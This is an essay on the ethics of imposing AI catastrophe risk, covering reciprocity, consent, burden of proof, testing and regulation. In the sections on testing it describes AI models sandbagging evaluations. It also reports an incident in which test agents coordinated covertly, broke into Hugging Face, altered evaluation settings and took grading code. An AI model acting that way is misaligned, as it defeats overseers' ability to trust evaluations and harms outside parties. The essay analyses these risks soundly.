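Reciprocity does not require every two people to impose comparable risks on each other. Patients impose no comparable risk on the makers of a vaccine, and the arrangement can still be fair because the patients benefit. The public also has little to offer AI developers in an exchange of risks. Hansson lets people exchange different kinds of risk, but a developer and a nurse who live in the same city already endanger each other through traffic and pollution. Those risks roughly cancel out, and the risk from AI comes on top of them. The fairness of frontier AI development therefore depends almost entirely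 on whether the public gets enough of the benefits.

Developers share the danger, but this helps less than one might expect. They get salaries, stock and perhaps fame, while other people face the same chance of death for a smaller reward. Sharing the danger also may not make developers careful enough. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity. One reason is that a person will die within decades anyway, whereas humanity might survive for a very long time. A 60-year-old developer who hopes to escape ageing may sincerely accept a risk that would not be worthwhile for his grandchildren.

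### If we don't, someone else will

Developers often say that stopping would only let a less careful rival go first. To assess this reply, we need to decide what to compare a launch with.

In the example, launching now looks good compared with never having frontier AI, because the person with 40 years left can expect 54 if she shares in the benefits. But using a world without frontier AI as the baseline resembles using life outside society, which made Hansson's fourth rule too weak.

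If the alternative is slower frontier AI, launching now reduces the same person's life expectancy by 4.9 years and brings her no benefit that she would not get later. It is hard to call the faster route fair to her when a slower one is available. People who would die during the wait can still object to it, but a benefit to them does not make the system work to her advantage.

If a rival will otherwise launch today with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the person with 40 years left expects 0.8 × 60 = 48 years. A careful developer who launches instead at a 10% risk raises that by six years, to 54. This is the strongest form of the race argument, but it assumes that the careful developer's launch prevents the rival's. If both launch and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and she expects only 43.2 years, fewer than if the rival had launched alone. A developer who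 relies on this argument therefore has to explain how launching first would stop others from launching.

The rival's conduct may also depend on the developer's. If two companies each go ahead only because the other will, each can truthfully cite the race as its excuse, and together they impose a risk that neither would have imposed alone. Hansson's criterion is useful here because it applies to the whole system, so the race can fail it even if each company is responding as well as it can to the other. If the race does fail, the companies and their governments have a reason to change the system.

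Whether AI developers can change the competition between them is partly a factual question. Bostrom thinks that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause alone for long. He also warns that a badly designed moratorium might move the work to military programmes or less cooperative countries. But he considers a limited agreement possible, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. Haggstrom accepts that there are political and commercial obstacles to slowing down, but replies that nobody may call them insurmountable before seriously trying to overcome them. That seems right as a reply to developers who use competition as an excuse. A company that has lobbied against a verifiable agreement helped to create the situation it cites, but one that has worked for such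 an agreement and failed to get it can argue with some credibility that its rivals would go ahead anyway.

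## Do the people at risk have a say, and must developers show that the risk is small?

A fair division of the benefits would not give people at risk the influence that Hansson requires in his 2013 book. The obvious way to give them that influence is to ask for their consent, as a surgeon asks a patient.

### Consent when nobody can opt out

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient learns what a treatment involves and can then refuse it. Hansson thinks this does not transfer to projects that affect whole populations. Nobody can list in advance everyone such a project will affect. Giving each of them the right to refuse would let one person stop the project, but without that right the procedure isn't informed consent. His most important objection is that consent comes too late. It lets people accept or reject a proposal someone else has finished, when they should have taken part in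 the whole decision, including the search for alternatives.

A public vote on whether to release a finished AI model would not cover choices developers had made years earlier, such as how fast to proceed and whether to build general-purpose models or more specialised ones for medicine.

Hansson allows that informed consent may still work between a company and individual customers or employees. A person who uses a chatbot may well consent to some of its risks, such as bad advice, because she can avoid them by not using it. But closing her account would not protect her from an AI catastrophe, so using the product does not count as accepting that risk. Her subscription may make her partly responsible for the danger, because it helps pay for stronger models, but it gives her no power to refuse it. People who never use AI have done nothing that could be taken as consent.

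### The taxi driver and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you would of course refuse.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, whose company was about to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences give Altman more reason for restraint. First, nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Second, the model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also endanger eight billion lives instead of four. Third, the driver asked the people at risk, which Altman did not do.

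The comparison of stakes is less clear than he suggests. For a passenger with 40 years left, a 1% risk of death takes away about five months of life expectancy, so five minutes is far too little in return. But if she were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, jumping might be sensible for her, and Bostrom thinks people now alive are in roughly that position. The driver should still ask the passengers, though, and the healthy ones might say no.

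Häggström wants collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not conclude that Altman needs everyone's individual permission. He draws on Hansson's work on consent, though not on the criterion of an equitable system, and like Hansson he rejects universal vetoes. He thinks geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate, is perhaps the closest analogy in the literature, because it too could affect nearly everyone. He expects advanced AI to disrupt every part of the labour market even without a catastrophe, so companies would need this consent anyway. In August 2025 he saw no sign of such elections.

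An election gives the losing side no way to opt out, so it isn't consent in the medical sense. It does give voters equal influence, which is closer to what Hansson asks for. But the leading companies are American, and most of the people at risk cannot vote in American elections. Häggström therefore wants strict regulation in the United States, followed soon by binding international agreements.

Opinion polls are a weak substitute for a say in the decision. Häggström cites press reports on polls from 2023 and 2025, in the United States and Britain, as signs of a silent majority for slowing the AI race, at least in the West. Such polls can show that developers lack public support, but respondents can only choose among the options a pollster wrote, and nobody has to act on their answers.

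### Deciding, benefiting and being exposed

Hermansson and Hansson's three-party model separates these three roles to describe more precisely who has a say. One person can have all three. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* lists seven questions, two of which are especially awkward for AI developers. One is whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure, as developers do. The other is whether some of the people at risk cannot be informed or included in the decision. Young children are an example, and elections would not help them.

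Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) connect these roles to domination, which in republican political theory means being subject to decisions in which one has no say. They adopt Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, in which imposing a risk on people dominates them if they depend on a more powerful decision-maker and cannot limit or control the decision-maker's ability to endanger them. Effective rules that both sides know about can remove the domination.

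Their example is a trial of self-driving taxis on public roads. The passengers depend on the developer, but they chose to ride and the developer is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers did not choose the risk, and apart from relying on existing traffic laws, they can do little except campaign for a ban.

Douglas and colleagues do not apply this to AI catastrophe, but in that case even paying customers are in the same position as the pedestrians. The idea of domination also explains what is wrong with a careful developer who answers to nobody, since everyone's safety depends on the developer staying careful. Douglas and colleagues count developers' own ethical responsibilities among the things that can prevent domination. That seems too generous, because a duty that nobody enforces leaves people as dependent as before.

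### How much risk, and how many times?

If people did have a say, they would have to decide how much risk to accept. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction that someone would accept from continued AI development.

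Some readers mistook Aaronson's limit for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he then gave a separate estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction, which also happened to be about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

Häggström says the acceptable limit is far below the present risk, but he does not give a figure. He does not derive one from expected deaths, because philosophers still dispute how to treat a tiny probability of an enormous loss. He also warns against applying any limit to one release at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 too, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

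If each release independently carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one over n releases is 0.98ⁿ. This chance falls from 50.3% after 34 releases to 49.3% after 35, so catastrophe is then more likely than not. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

The risks from different releases are probably not independent, however. Suppose the whole 2% comes from uncertainty about one training method that every company uses, and that any flaw would be apparent immediately. If the first release were safe, the next 34 would add no risk. But stronger models bring new dangers, so some of the risk will add up. A limit on total risk is therefore safer than a limit on each release.

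A record of many releases without a catastrophe, which developers may cite in reply, is weak evidence that the risk is small. If every release carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, there would still be about a 70% chance of getting through 35 releases without one. It would take about 300 releases for that chance to fall below 5%. Even 300 safe releases would be little evidence about models stronger than any of those released. And where the danger is extinction, anyone around to check the record will find no extinction in it, however high the risk was.

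### Estimates and their critics

Estimates of the overall danger differ widely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put it at 10 to 25% in 2023, and Häggström judged in 2025 that it was well into double digits. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considers current models low-risk. These are all personal judgements, and they cover different events and periods, so an average would mean very little.

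Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove such scenarios, and that attention to them hinders the regulation of harms that AI already causes. They would rather study how companies and institutions use AI now, since any future catastrophe would have to start from that use.

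Their criticism is a good reason to distrust precise percentages. But they searched for papers in September 2024, so their review leaves out most of what researchers have since learned about how AI agents behave. The uncertainty also doesn't favour developers. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 2% or 20%, developers can't show that it is small, so it matters a great deal whether they are required to show this.

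### Who has to prove what?

Häggström thinks developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model. He recalls that before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on earth. Three of them looked into it and found this very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that the risks needed more research, and released the model. Nothing terrible happened in either case, but the people in charge could not have known that in advance.

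Hansson's standard requires developers to show that a system works to the advantage of each person exposed, which is somewhat different from showing that the risk is small. Even a tiny risk may be unjustified for someone who gets nothing from the system, while a dying patient might have good reason to accept a fairly large one. Developers still have to put some upper limit on the risk to show that the system works to someone's advantage.

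Companies look for such limits by testing their models. Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, testers rated how dangerous a model was in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. The highest rating became the model's overall risk level, which determined what the framework allowed OpenAI to do with it.

Häggström finds three faults with tests of this kind. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and people tend to keep finding new abilities in advanced models for months after release. A clever model may also hide its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, so testers can rely on the result only if they already trust the model. Finally, testers must run the model to test it, so if it is dangerously good at manipulating people, they will be the first exposed.

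He concludes that the procedure is largely circular and, strictly speaking, useless. This goes too far, because a model that displays a dangerous ability in a test has that ability, even if it may be hiding others. Tests can therefore give developers good reason to stop. They give much weaker reason to go ahead, which is what developers must justify if the burden of proof is on them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

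In July 2026 a safety test harmed an outsider. OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Five agents also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code from OpenAI's own computers, according to a company statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

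This was very far from a catastrophe, but it supports two of Häggström's objections, because the danger arose during testing and the agents interfered with the test. In the three-party model, OpenAI made the decision and stood to benefit from the results, while Hugging Face was exposed to the risk and had no say in the evaluation.

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The possibility of such lawsuits gives people outside a company some protection from the harm it might cause, but little protection from extinction.

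### Oversight in 2026

That autumn, two companies gave outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Both arrangements should help the public learn about the risks. But the right to publish does not let evaluators stop a release, and the companies chose the evaluators.

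In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Voters would then have some indirect influence through the government, at least in the United States.

How much this would achieve depends on what the government has to prove. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that Anthropic had earlier circulated a bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is almost the reverse of what Häggström demands. While experts disagree about whether the risk is 2% or 25%, the government could rarely prove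 that a catastrophe was imminent, so it could rarely block a model.

Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman would put the burden of proof on developers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they propose that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. But if the companies set these limits among themselves, the public has no more say than before. The proposal also requires a good measure of ability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

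David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the companies it is supposed to control, for example by imposing costs that large firms can afford but new rivals cannot. Hansson's readers have reason to take the charge seriously, because a company that drafts its own rules has far more influence than the people it endangers. But the charge is an objection to letting companies write the rules, and legislators could answer it by writing stricter ones themselves.

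### Would a demand for proof stop innovation?

People also worry that a demand for proof would block useful technology. Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electric power and cars. He also blames the opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s for making it so expensive that the world burned more fossil fuel instead. Hansson's criterion can account for that mistake, because air pollution from coal is also a risk that people impose on one another. And societies could correct the mistakes they made with cars and electricity, which would be impossible after human extinction.

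Proof need not mean certainty, either. Since August 2025, the European Union has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks these models might pose. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that EU law also requires regulators to keep their demands for evidence proportionate. A test must reveal enough about the risk, be no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and be worth the burden it imposes.

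Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. For example, testers who want to find out whether a model could help hackers might first show it the section of code that contains a flaw. If the model can't exploit the flaw even with this help, it is unlikely to manage a real attack, and testing can stop. If it succeeds, the testers run larger and more realistic tests until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. How confident they need to be is still an open question.

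This would spare weak models most of the burden. But it relies on models performing as well as they can, and a model could sandbag by deliberately failing the initial test, and so avoid the more extensive ones. Regulators would need a reliable way to detect sandbagging before they could treat a capable model's failure as evidence of safety.
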